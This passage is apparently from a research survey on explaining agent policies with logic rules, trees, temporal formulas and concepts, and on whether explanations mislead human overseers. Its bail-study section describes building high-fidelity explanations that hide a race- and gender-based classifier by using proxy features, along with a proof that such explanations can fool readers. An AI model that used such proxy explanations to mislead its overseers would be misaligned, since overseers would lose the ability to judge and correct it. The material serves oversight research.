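Relational words describe where things are in relation to the agent, while coordinates give fixed positions such as "column 5". The trees with relational words did as well as the Prolog rules, so the difference came from the vocabulary rather than the form of the explanation. Relational words also made the trees shorter. The typical tree had 359 leaves (final branches) with coordinates and 17 with relational words, while the Prolog program had nine rules.

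However, much of the rules' computation happens inside one predicate, `nav`, which finds the shortest path to an object and returns the next move. "Go to the key" therefore takes a single condition. If the network sometimes takes a detour, a rule built on `nav` will give the shortest path instead. The Prolog rules agreed with the network in about 91% of situations on the original grid, while the trees with relational words agreed in almost 99%. The rules score well partly because `nav` is good at finding paths, so their score is not evidence that the network finds paths in the same way.

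### Good players and good descriptions

Learned rules can have high fidelity and still perform badly, like the simple model of the Ms. Pac-Man agent. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One of Garrido-Merchán's programs, with nine rules, matched the network's actions in about 90% of situations. It scored about 210 points, compared with the network's 490, because small errors accumulated until the pole fell.

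The cost of such errors depends on where they occur. Garrido-Merchán uses a known identity for the reward lost when rules replace a network:

loss = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ d(s) × A(s).

The sum runs over the situations s in which the network and the rules choose different actions. d(s) is the share of time the network spends in s, with later steps counting for less. A(s) is how much better the network's action is than the rules' action, assuming the rules choose every action afterwards. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

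With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 0.99 per step, rules that disagree with the agent 5% of the time could in theory earn about 990 points less than the agent. In one maze with 16,944 possible situations, rules with that level of disagreement actually earned 0.073 more. An overseer could use the same formula to find the disagreements that reduce reward the most. But A(s) measures only the agent's own reward. If a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, a disagreement about yielding to pedestrians might look minor.

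Coppens and colleagues found in a Mario game that rules can agree with a trained network's actions and still perform poorly. They trained the network on one level, recorded 50 episodes and learned rules based on the objects around Mario. To make the rules easier to read, they used only the quarter of the view above and in front of Mario and left out conditions of the form "is not". Of the ten resulting rules, seven made Mario jump and three made him move right. Jumping was most often the best action, but the rules made Mario jump so often that he couldn't finish the level.

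They then ran the network again, recorded the situations where a rule didn't match its behavior, and split the faulty rules into more specific ones. The new rules scored about as well as the network over 50 episodes. The repair also expanded the language the rules were written in. One new rule has seven conditions, and four of them use the "is not" form that the first version left out.

The same method first summarized the behavior of an agent in a 20 by 20 grid as two rules: go right until the edge, then go up. These rules led straight through a patch of mud that the agent walked around. Coppens and colleagues added the detour in the second stage because mud carried a 10-point penalty. They would have had no reason to refine the rules to include a habit that didn't affect the score.

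Treating several actions as equally good carries a similar risk. It allows shorter rules, because the learner can choose whichever action makes a rule simplest, but it can hide which action the agent prefers. For example, two routes may earn a delivery robot the same reward even though one passes a school, and the rule may not show which route the robot prefers.

Garrido-Merchán goes further and edits the rules to earn more reward. With networks whose training had stopped early, the edited programs outscored the network in all 15 runs, while their average disagreement with the network's preferred action rose from 29% to 32%. Garrido-Merchán calls the result a repaired program rather than a faithful copy. That is fine if the program replaces the network, but an overseer using it to judge the network would be reading about a higher-scoring agent than the one in use.

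### Adding time to the language

Temporal logic is one way to supply the missing words for time. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote et al., 2025) presents PriTL, a program that learns formulas that use "eventually" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U), together with a minimum probability. PriTL takes a group of good strategies and a group of bad ones, and looks for a short formula that is true of every good strategy and no bad one.

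One experiment with PriTL compared two groups of agents crossing a slippery frozen lake with several holes and two campsites, a and b. The good agents had learned to reach campsite a without falling into a hole, while the bad ones had learned only to reach it. PriTL returned a formula meaning "the probability of never falling into a hole is above 76%". The formula leaves out the campsite because both groups go there. It describes the difference between the groups, so an overseer shouldn't read it as a full account of what the good agents do.

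Another task was to visit a and then b, which the language can express as F(a ∧ F b). The bad strategies came from earlier in training and completed the task less reliably. From ten strategies, PriTL learned only that the good ones very probably reach b. From larger samples, it learned that they very probably reach a and very probably reach b. Roy and colleagues rightly call this formula more precise, but it leaves out the order, so it would also be true of an agent that always visits b first.

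The formulas with and without the order both have a size of five by the paper's count, so length doesn't explain the omission in the larger samples. To get a formula that includes the order, an overseer could add a bad strategy that reliably visits b and then a, but never returns to b. The formula without the order would also be true of that strategy, so PriTL would have to reject that formula.

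## Do explanations with words left out mislead people?

An explanation can leave out an important word and still have high fidelity. An overseer who reads it might notice the gap, or might approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. We need experiments with readers to learn which is more likely, and the most direct one is about bail.

### The bail study

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) uses the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US state courts. Each record has 37 features, such as age, race and past arrests. Its label is "risky" if the defendant fled or committed another crime and "not risky" otherwise.

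They first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students found race and gender the least acceptable, and prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court the most acceptable.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that these students ought to reject. It uses race and gender, ignores both of the welcome features, and is right about 83% of the defendants in the test data. One of its rules labels a Black man who doesn't pay rent as risky. The classifier is itself a short list of if-then rules, so they could show it directly to some students and treat it as a black box for the others.

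A program then searched for short sets of rules with high fidelity to the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani kept a feature out of an explanation by removing every condition that mentions it from the program's options, as an ILP user would by deleting a `modeb` declaration. They brought a feature in by giving a bonus to explanations that contain it.

Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of three explanations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

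| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the welcome pair | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

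Differences in fidelity can't account for this, because the three explanations are within two points of each other and the one with the highest fidelity was trusted least. The students' written reasons were also mainly about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told everyone beforehand that the explanations were only correlational, so a warning of that kind does not seem to be enough.

The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but 41 people in four groups makes about ten each. At that size, a gap as large as the one between 10% and 70% would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. The gap between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so we can't tell whether the welcome features added any trust. The paper's headline figure, a 9.8-fold increase in trust, is also fragile, because the 9.1% baseline is presumably one person in eleven, and a second such person would have roughly halved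 the increase.

The fidelity scores may also be less impressive than they look. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report how often the classifier calls a defendant risky. If it rarely does, even an explanation that says no defendant is risky would have high fidelity.

### Why perfect fidelity doesn't help

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading. Let x₁ be a feature that readers approve of and x₂ one that they reject, and suppose that the two are equal in every case. The classifier B and the explanation E are:

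- B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise
- E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

B and E always agree, so E has 100% fidelity. But B uses only the rejected feature and E uses only the approved one, so a reader of E would accept B, though they would reject it if they saw its rule. x₁ is a proxy, like "evening" for the delivery robot, except that the match is perfect. B and E would disagree only on an artificial case, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

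Real features rarely match this well, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. It assumes a simple reader, who trusts a classifier if its explanation contains the approved features, contains none of the rejected ones, and disagrees with the classifier in at most a share t of cases. Write L(F,G) for the share of cases in which F and G disagree. The theorem involves four models:

- B is the classifier, which uses rejected features.
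- E is the best explanation of B, with no restriction on its features.
- B₊ is the closest match to B among classifiers that readers would accept. Let r = L(B₊,B).
- E₊ is the best explanation of B₊ that readers would accept. Let a be the extra error it has, compared with the best unrestricted explanation of B₊.

The theorem states that E₊ will mislead this reader if

L(E,B) + 2r + a ≤ t.

The proof relies on the fact that if two models disagree about a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. Therefore L(E₊,B) is at most L(E₊,B₊) + r, and L(E,B₊) is at most L(E,B) + r. The definition of a means that L(E₊,B₊) is at most L(E,B₊) + a. Together, these give L(E₊,B) ≤ L(E,B) + 2r + a.

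For example, suppose the best explanation is wrong in 1% of cases, r is 1.5% and a is 0.5%. Then E₊ is wrong in at most 4.5% of cases, so a reader who demands 95% fidelity will accept it.

The condition mostly depends on r, which is small when the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the forbidden ones, as a zip code may be for race. Before reading any explanation, an overseer could therefore train a model to predict the forbidden feature from the permitted ones. If the model succeeds, an explanation's high fidelity is no evidence that the system doesn't use the forbidden feature.

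### Do readers judge the model or the words?

Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, first published in 2019, seems to have no exact replication, but a much larger experiment isolated the effect of vocabulary. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone got the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

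The highlights came from two real models whose vocabularies shared no words. Each set of highlights was accurate for its own model, but the models gave the same 14 answers, so nobody could have told from the answers which model was in use.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 when they saw the job words and 2.54 when they saw the gender words. Their behavior changed less. People who saw the gender words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, but these overrides were no more accurate. All three groups were right between 56.9% and 59.5% of the time, and someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

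The gender words made the errors more even between women and men. Without explanations, people mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. With the gender words, the gap was 9.7 points. The gap shrank because people shifted errors from women to men, not because they got better at spotting bad advice.

Mentioning a feature doesn't help if readers don't see why it matters. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people loan applications with predictions from a model biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Explanations helped people notice the bias when they showed the weight of gender, but not when they showed the weight of the university.

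Both kinds of explanation still led people to accept fewer women than they did with the predictions alone. Some participants came up with their own reasons for the university's negative weight, writing for example that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". An overseer who reads a proxy rule might do the same, because it is easy to invent a plausible reason why evenings are difficult for a delivery robot.

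### Does more detail make up for a missing word?

In an extreme test of this, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, which sounds good but is worse than predicting that everyone passes (94.8%).

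Each of 83 people judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. The shortest version of the explanation gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and some basic facts about the model's origin. The longest added accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

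People with the longest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than people with the shortest version did. Of the 28 people with the shortest version, 12 wrote that there might be a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody worked out the full rule. Extra detail therefore made the omission harder to notice, at least for members of the public who saw only eight cases.

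Other recent experiments had similar results. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 162 people and found that trust was higher when predictions came with potentially misleading explanations than when they came alone. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), a study with 160 participants, people who received correct AI advice with incorrect explanations picked up flawed reasoning that continued to hinder them after the AI's help ended. An overseer who reads a high-fidelity proxy rule is in a similar position, since the rule's predictions are right but the reason it gives is wrong.

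The effect is not universal. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Perhaps misleading explanations influence people less when they already have opinions about the subject.

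Explanations also have less influence on people who don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the same team was surprised to find that many participants spent little time on the explanations. Those who do read them may look for the wrong things. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people answering questions together with an AI relied more on surface features of explanations, such as quotations, than on coherent reasoning, even though coherent reasoning was a strong sign that the AI's answer was correct.

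### When a complete explanation is too hard

An explanation can do harm even when it gives the whole rule correctly. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using a disguised version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). In their Island Game, nine territories lie on three islands and carry symbols for resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource.

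An ILP system had learned rules for positions where a player can win in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is short: the player chooses a move that gives them two pairs and leaves their opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The three-move rule builds on the two-move rule and takes seven rules to write out in full.

Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online. Participants answered 15 questions, practiced on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During practice, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group received the rules, in words and pictures. The researchers compared the 58 participants whose first scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 in each group.

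The rules made no clear difference for one-move wins. For two-move wins, people given the rules did better than those who weren't (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference 2.8% of the time). For three-move wins, people given the rules got worse (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". It must be small enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The one-move rule saves no effort, and the three-move rule is too big to learn. They measure an explanation's size by the number of programs a reader would have to search to find the right one, using the same formula as Cropper's upper limit for learners that use metarules. The game has four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule, so two rules give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million,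 and seven give about 34 billion. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, they estimate that the limit is two rules for the online group and four for a group of students.

The evidence for these limits is thin because they come from the same experiment they are supposed to explain. The comparison of scores included only nine students, two of whom had practiced without the rules. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attribute partly to adults already knowing the game. All of these trials measured how well people play, so it is still unknown whether a rule that is too big to learn also makes people worse at judging an agent.

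Adding the right word to the language can make an explanation shorter, though. The two-move rule is easy to state only because someone gave the system a predicate that counts pairs. An earlier system without that predicate had to define a two-move win through the opponent's possible replies, and that definition takes more effort to apply.

### Letting readers ask about the missing word

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a remedy that keeps each explanation short but lets readers choose some of its words. Six law students who had not taken part in the main comparison could request other explanations of the same classifier. If they asked how it treats defendants of different races and genders, for example, the program would return a separate set of rules for each group. Only one of the six trusted the classifier.

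One person in six is 16.7%, which is close to the 9.1% of students who trusted the classifier after seeing it directly. But with only six people, the standard 95% interval for the true share runs from 0.4% to 64%, so the result justifies little beyond running a larger study.

Asking also works only if the reader thinks of the right word and the data include it. The second condition matters in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), which writes explanations in logic and identifies proxies through background knowledge, such as the fact that everyone with attributes P and M also has the protected attribute G. The paper proves that if the background knowledge does not mention G, no feature counts as a proxy. The system may still discriminate, but explanations in that language cannot express it.

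Someone else can tell people about the connection that an explanation leaves out. After a first round of loan decisions, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants which universities had mostly women students. Participants who had this information and also saw explanations showing how much weight the model gave to the university were more likely to call the model unfair, and they accepted more women than before. But their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone harm that the explanations had caused.

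A newer experiment is more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without special expertise decided parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. They showed less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they decided alone, but did only marginally better than with the recommendations by themselves, which the researchers had deliberately balanced.

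Daish and colleagues generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to such a display but doesn't show whether anyone can produce an accurate one. To build an accurate display for a real system, someone would first have to suspect that ethnicity matters and have the data to check.

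## Can an explainer notice that its vocabulary is too small?

Readers can ask about a missing word only if they think of it, but a program that writes explanations can check whether any of its words fits the evidence and report when none does. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) builds this check into a method for explaining an agent's plans.

### Striking out concepts

The method answers questions like "Why didn't you do this instead?" In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key. A user asks why it doesn't just walk left, and the program has to explain why that would fail.

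Users first supply a list of concepts, such as "is on a ladder". For each one, the program needs situations where it is true and situations where it is false, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The program then searches for a precondition, something that must be true for the action to work:

1. Simulate the user's plan until an action fails, and list every concept that is absent at that moment.
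2. Sample other situations by taking random actions from points along the two plans, and try the failed action in each.
3. Whenever the action works, strike out every listed concept that is absent there, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. When the sampling budget runs out, give one of the remaining concepts as the explanation. If the list becomes empty before then, report that the vocabulary is insufficient.

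Here is an invented run with three concepts:

| Walking left | `no_skull_on_left` | `has_key` | `on_top_floor` |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | absent | absent | absent |
| works | present | absent | present |
| works | present | present | absent |

The second row strikes out `has_key` and the third strikes out `on_top_floor`, which leaves the right answer, `no_skull_on_left`. If nobody had supplied that concept, the list would now be empty. With perfect classifiers, the program never strikes out a real precondition, because a real precondition is present whenever the action works.

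These explanations describe the task as the agent's internal model represents it. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the explanations could create undeserved trust if the agent doesn't act in line with that model. Overseers usually want to know about the agent's choices. We could adapt the procedure to explain those by treating a choice as the outcome, although the paper doesn't test this.

For the delivery robot, the explainer would look for a concept that was absent when the robot failed to yield but present whenever it yielded. Suppose the vocabulary contains `on_time` and `marked`, and the robot fails to yield when it is late at an unmarked crossing, where both are absent. The robot yields when it is late at a marked crossing, which rules out `on_time`, and when it is on time at an unmarked crossing, which rules out `marked`. No candidate is left, so the alarm goes off even though the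 vocabulary has both relevant words. This happens because the robot needs only one of the two conditions, and the list contains only single concepts.

Sreedharan and colleagues handle such cases with compound concepts like "on time or marked". A program can compute these from the existing classifiers, so it makes sense to try them before asking anyone for new words, though 20 concepts already give 190 pairs to test.

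### When the alarm stays silent

If the right concept is missing, the alarm works only if sampling eliminates all the others. An irrelevant concept that is present in a share q of the situations where the action works survives n independent samples with probability qⁿ:

| Present in | Survives 100 samples | Survives 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 99.95% | 0.95 | 0.78 |

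With 20 such concepts on the list, each with a 0.007 chance of surviving 500 samples, the chance that at least one survives is about 12% if they vary independently. Samples from a random walk are not independent, and those where the action fails eliminate nothing, so 500 samples are less effective than 500 independent tests.

Sreedharan and colleagues added the negation of every concept, which easily produces concepts this common. In Montezuma's Revenge, their original concepts were true in 0.05% to 20.6% of sampled situations, so the negations were true in 79.4% to 99.95%. A negation gets onto the list only if the original concept was true at the failure. The alarm is therefore most likely to fail to go off when an action fails in unusual circumstances. For example, if the agent was on a rope when the action failed, "it must not be on a rope" could stay on the list even though the rope had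 nothing to do with the failure.

No amount of sampling can rule out a perfect proxy. If a lamp is lit exactly when a switch is on, and the vocabulary includes the lamp but not the switch, the program will use the lamp in its explanation.

Imperfect classifiers cause false alarms instead. If a classifier overlooks the true precondition 1% of the time, the precondition has only a 0.7% chance of staying on the list after 500 samples in which the action works. This happened in the Montezuma tests. The classifiers were 99.72% accurate on average, but some of the less accurate ones missed the right concept, which left the list empty.

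### Confidence and cost

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore used probabilities instead of striking concepts out. Each concept starts with some probability of being a precondition, and the program drops it only when that probability falls below 1%. If we ignore classifier errors, each working situation that contains the concept multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by 1/p, where p is the share of all situations that contain it. Ten such observations multiply the odds by 1,024 for a concept found in half of all situations, but only by 1.1 for one found in 99%.

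This calculation assumes that irrelevant concepts are equally common whether or not the action works. A proxy for a missing precondition violates that assumption. If the lamp is lit half the time, ten observations raise the estimated probability that it is a precondition from 50% to 99.9%, so high confidence doesn't rule out a proxy.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the assumption on one game and found differences of less than two percentage points. For a similar assumption about costs in a second game, they left out concepts highly correlated with the real cause, which are the concepts most likely to violate that assumption.

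The cost version applies when the user's plan would work but would cost more than the agent's. For each step of the user's plan, the program looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost. For example, in a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's plan costs 20 in total. The program tries one concept per step, then two, and so on, until the minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. If it runs out of concepts first, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

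The program estimates each minimum from the lowest cost in its samples. More samples can lower that estimate but never raise it, so with too few, the estimate may be too high. The program may then attribute a high cost to an irrelevant concept and raise no alarm.

### Tests with the right concepts available

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failed plans in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, pushing works only after the player turns on a switch. In others, pushing carries a larger penalty while the switch is off or when the player stands on a pink cell.

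The program found the right concept every time, but that concept was always in the vocabulary it was given. For Montezuma, the researchers chose ten concepts per screen themselves and made sure these covered the failures. For Sokoban, they asked students who had played the games which concepts mattered for particular actions. After dropping those that rarely came up, they had 18 concepts for the switch game, including `switch_on`, and 32 for the pink-cell game, including `on_pink_cell`.

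These tests show that the method can pick the right concept from a list, but they don't measure how reliably it detects that the right one is missing. A follow-up experiment could measure this by deleting `switch_on` and counting how often the list becomes empty and how often the program names something else.

The user study also used correct explanations. Given a choice between a missing precondition and a plain statement of which action had failed, 19 of 20 people found the precondition more useful. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a list of the cost of each step. (The paper's appendix gives 14 of 20, which would not be statistically significant.)

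In another part of the study, people played the Sokoban game with the switch and saw an explanation whenever they made an invalid move. One group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter most to a trained agent. The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who didn't report looking at the explanations.

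| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The first group had a large advantage because the explanation stated the hidden rule, while the map only highlighted the switch. The result is good evidence for using words when the right word is available, but we can't tell from it how people would react to a proxy or to a message that no explanation was found.

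### Same description, different action

Another signal is a clash, in which an agent acts differently in two situations that have the same description. If the policy has no randomness, a single clash proves that the vocabulary is too small. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, similarly call a set of concepts incomplete if the outcome remains uncertain even when every concept's value is known.

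Clashes reveal lost exceptions. If the vocabulary lacks "late", for example, they reveal the robot's failures. They also expose an imperfect proxy such as "evening", because the robot sometimes yields at unmarked crossings in the evening. They don't reveal rules that are too general because the grammar is restrictive. If the vocabulary contains "late" and "unmarked" but a rule may use only one of them, there are no clashes, which is a sign that the overseer needs to change the grammar rather than add words.

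Clashes won't appear if the vocabulary contains a perfect proxy for the missing concept, and they are hard to find if the vocabulary is large. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow about a million descriptions. If 1,000 encounters were spread evenly over those descriptions, we would expect only about 0.5 pairs of encounters with the same description, so there would be almost nothing to compare. Real encounters cluster more, but a report of "no clashes" should still include the number of matching pairs.

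Clashes can also come from randomness in the policy. In a simulator, an overseer can check for this by rerunning exactly the same situation several times.

### Predictions that fail after an intervention

Staged encounters can expose even a proxy that fits every trace, if someone can separate the proxy from the real cause. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this kind of reasoning to test claims based on saliency maps of Atari agents. They found that such claims are often unfalsifiable and recommended using the maps only for exploration.

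A failed prediction shows that a rule is wrong, but not that the vocabulary lacks a word. Adding a second condition that the vocabulary already contains may fix an overgeneral rule. The language needs to change only if no permitted rule fits both the old and the new cases. Interventions also can't reveal exceptions that nobody thinks to test.

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts labeled concepts, such as "has a hooked beak", and then uses them to predict an answer, such as the species of bird. If the model gets a concept wrong, an overseer can correct the concept and see whether the answer improves. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes this intervention as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

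Verghese and colleagues found that corrections can make predictions worse, and that this is associated with incomplete sets of concepts. But many newer models have an extra, unnamed channel for information that the concepts leave out. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a model of this kind that improves predictions when concepts are missing and still responds well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such channels are often necessary because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, but acknowledges that the concepts then can't fully explain the model's predictions. A model could therefore respond properly to every correction even though an important part of its answer depends on information that none of its concepts name.

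The result also depends on how many concepts the overseer corrects. Verghese and colleagues report that training a model to do well when all its concepts are correct does not reliably prevent harm when someone corrects only a few. People would rarely check every concept if there were hundreds.

### Completeness scores

A completeness score measures a whole vocabulary at once. The best-known version comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*:

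score = (best accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Unlike the completeness measure of Fudenberg and colleagues, this score compares the concepts with the network itself, so it can show that the vocabulary is inadequate.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate why the set matters with a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts are true. Each concept is true half the time, independently of the others. The score is 1 with all the concepts but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the missing concept can always flip the answer. A list of concepts that are each related to the output could therefore still explain very little, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) also points out.

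Rare behavior can make the score misleading. If we treat the delivery robot's actual behavior as the correct answer, its own accuracy is 100%, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal:

| Vocabulary | Best fidelity | Score if guessing is a coin flip | Score if guessing is "always yields" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no words at all | 95% | 0.90 | 0 |
| unmarked | 95% | 0.90 | 0 |
| evening, unmarked | 98.3% | 0.97 | 0.66 |
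| late, unmarked | 100% | 1 | 1 |

An overseer who saw only the third column might accept an empty vocabulary. Comparing with the most common action or scoring each action separately avoids this. Yeh and colleagues define a version for separate classes.

The score also measures accuracy against the true labels rather than agreement with the network. In one experiment, a network correctly classified 90% of film reviews as positive or negative, and four automatically discovered concepts scored 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, that score means predictions from the concepts were correct for about 88.8% of reviews. Those predictions could differ from the network's on as few as 1.2% of reviews, or on as many as 21.2% if the two never made a mistake on the same review.

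*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the network's outputs can be recovered from the concepts. Any function from concepts to outputs is allowed, even a lookup table that memorizes the inputs used to fit it, so the score is informative only on other inputs. The score also depends on the mix of inputs, so it can fail to reveal a missing concept that matters only in unfamiliar situations.

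Completeness scores can detect lost exceptions and words that matter only in combination. They can't detect a perfect proxy, which would score 1. Yeh and colleagues also note that a set of concepts can score very high and still make no sense to people. The score doesn't cover the grammar either, and the function that links concepts to outputs may be far more complicated than any rule an overseer could read.

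### Asking for the missing word

None of these signals identifies the missing word. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest asking the user for more concepts. Users might offer irrelevant ones, so the program could highlight the parts of the screen that seem important and ask for concepts related to them. It would then test each suggestion the same way as the original concepts. Clashes might work even better as prompts. An overseer could compare two situations that have the same description but different actions, and try to name what differs.

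Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, expect most lists of concepts to be incomplete. They warn that a program using such a list to interpret human input may settle on a wrong interpretation based on its existing concepts when it needs a new concept. They recommend that the program always keep some uncertainty about its interpretation.

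They also propose "vocabulary reconciliation", in which people and the program add to each other's vocabulary and resolve differences in how they apply the same word. If an AI system is better than people at a task, people may have no suitable word for what it does. The system would first have to teach them the concept, perhaps with methods from tutoring software.

Learning a new concept took a few hundred answers from a user in the one small test that measured this. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur et al., 2022) used a simple version of Minecraft in which an agent had to deliver a ladder. The user wanted the agent to stay out of a storage area, but the program had no concept for that area. It could detect when the agent was holding a broken ladder, which the agent could pick up only in storage, so the moments just before it picked one up were good examples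 of being there.

The program needed 303 labels from the user, or about 380 when the known concept was less directly connected to the missing one. The trained agent then always completed the task and never entered the storage area. However, the user was a simulation that made no mistakes, and the missing concept was specified from the start. An overseer who finds an unexplained clash first has to work out which concept is missing, unless a program can create a suitable predicate on its own.

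## Can inventing new predicates repair the vocabulary?

Some ILP systems can create predicates that nobody supplied, which is called predicate invention. In the standard example, a system knows who is whose mother and father and has to learn `grandparent`. Without invention, it needs four rules:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- mother(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), mother(Y,Z).
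grandparent(X,Z) :- father(X,Y), father(Y,Z).
```

With invention, it needs three:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The name `inv` is a placeholder, but a reader can recognize the relation as "parent". The new program has 7 literals instead of 12.

Cropper and Morel (*Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, 2021) call inventing a predicate useful if it allows a shorter solution, and necessary if the hypothesis space contains no solution without it. Invention is useful but not necessary for learning `grandparent`, unless the user allows at most three rules.

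Sometimes invention is necessary however many rules the user allows. Suppose `road(A,B)` means that a vehicle can drive directly from A to B, and the target is `on_loop(A)`, which is true of places that a vehicle can leave and return to:

```
on_loop(A) :- inv(A,A).
inv(A,B) :- road(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- road(A,C), inv(C,B).
```

Here `inv` means "can reach". Without it, the learner needs separate rules for loops of two roads, three roads and so on. The recursive rule `on_loop(A) :- road(A,B), on_loop(B)` is too broad to replace them, because it also covers places that lead to a loop but aren't on one.

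### How systems invent predicates

Early attempts at predicate invention failed partly because it was unclear how many arguments a new predicate should have and in what order (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020, *Turning 30*). Progol and Aleph therefore don't support predicate invention.

A later system, Metagol, settles these questions with metarules. The chain metarule allows only two conditions per rule, so to drop the first four elements of a list, Metagol has to split the task in half:

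```
f(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
```

Metagol can invent only what its templates permit, and the user has to supply the templates.

Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, needs no templates. It extends Popper by letting the constraint solver that generates programs use names for new predicates. If a program may have n rules, POPPI makes n − 1 names available. The solver chooses how many arguments each new predicate takes, and POPPI infers their types from how the program uses them. Every invented predicate must have a definition and appear in the body of some rule.

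In one experiment, the systems had to learn a plan that moves a robot a fixed number of steps to the right, given only the predicate `right` for a single step. For 16 steps, the shortest plan without invention is much longer than the plans that Cropper and Morel report for the two systems with invention:

| System | Rules | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| Popper (no invention) | 1 | 17 |
| Metagol | 4 | 12 |
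| POPPI | 2 | 10 |

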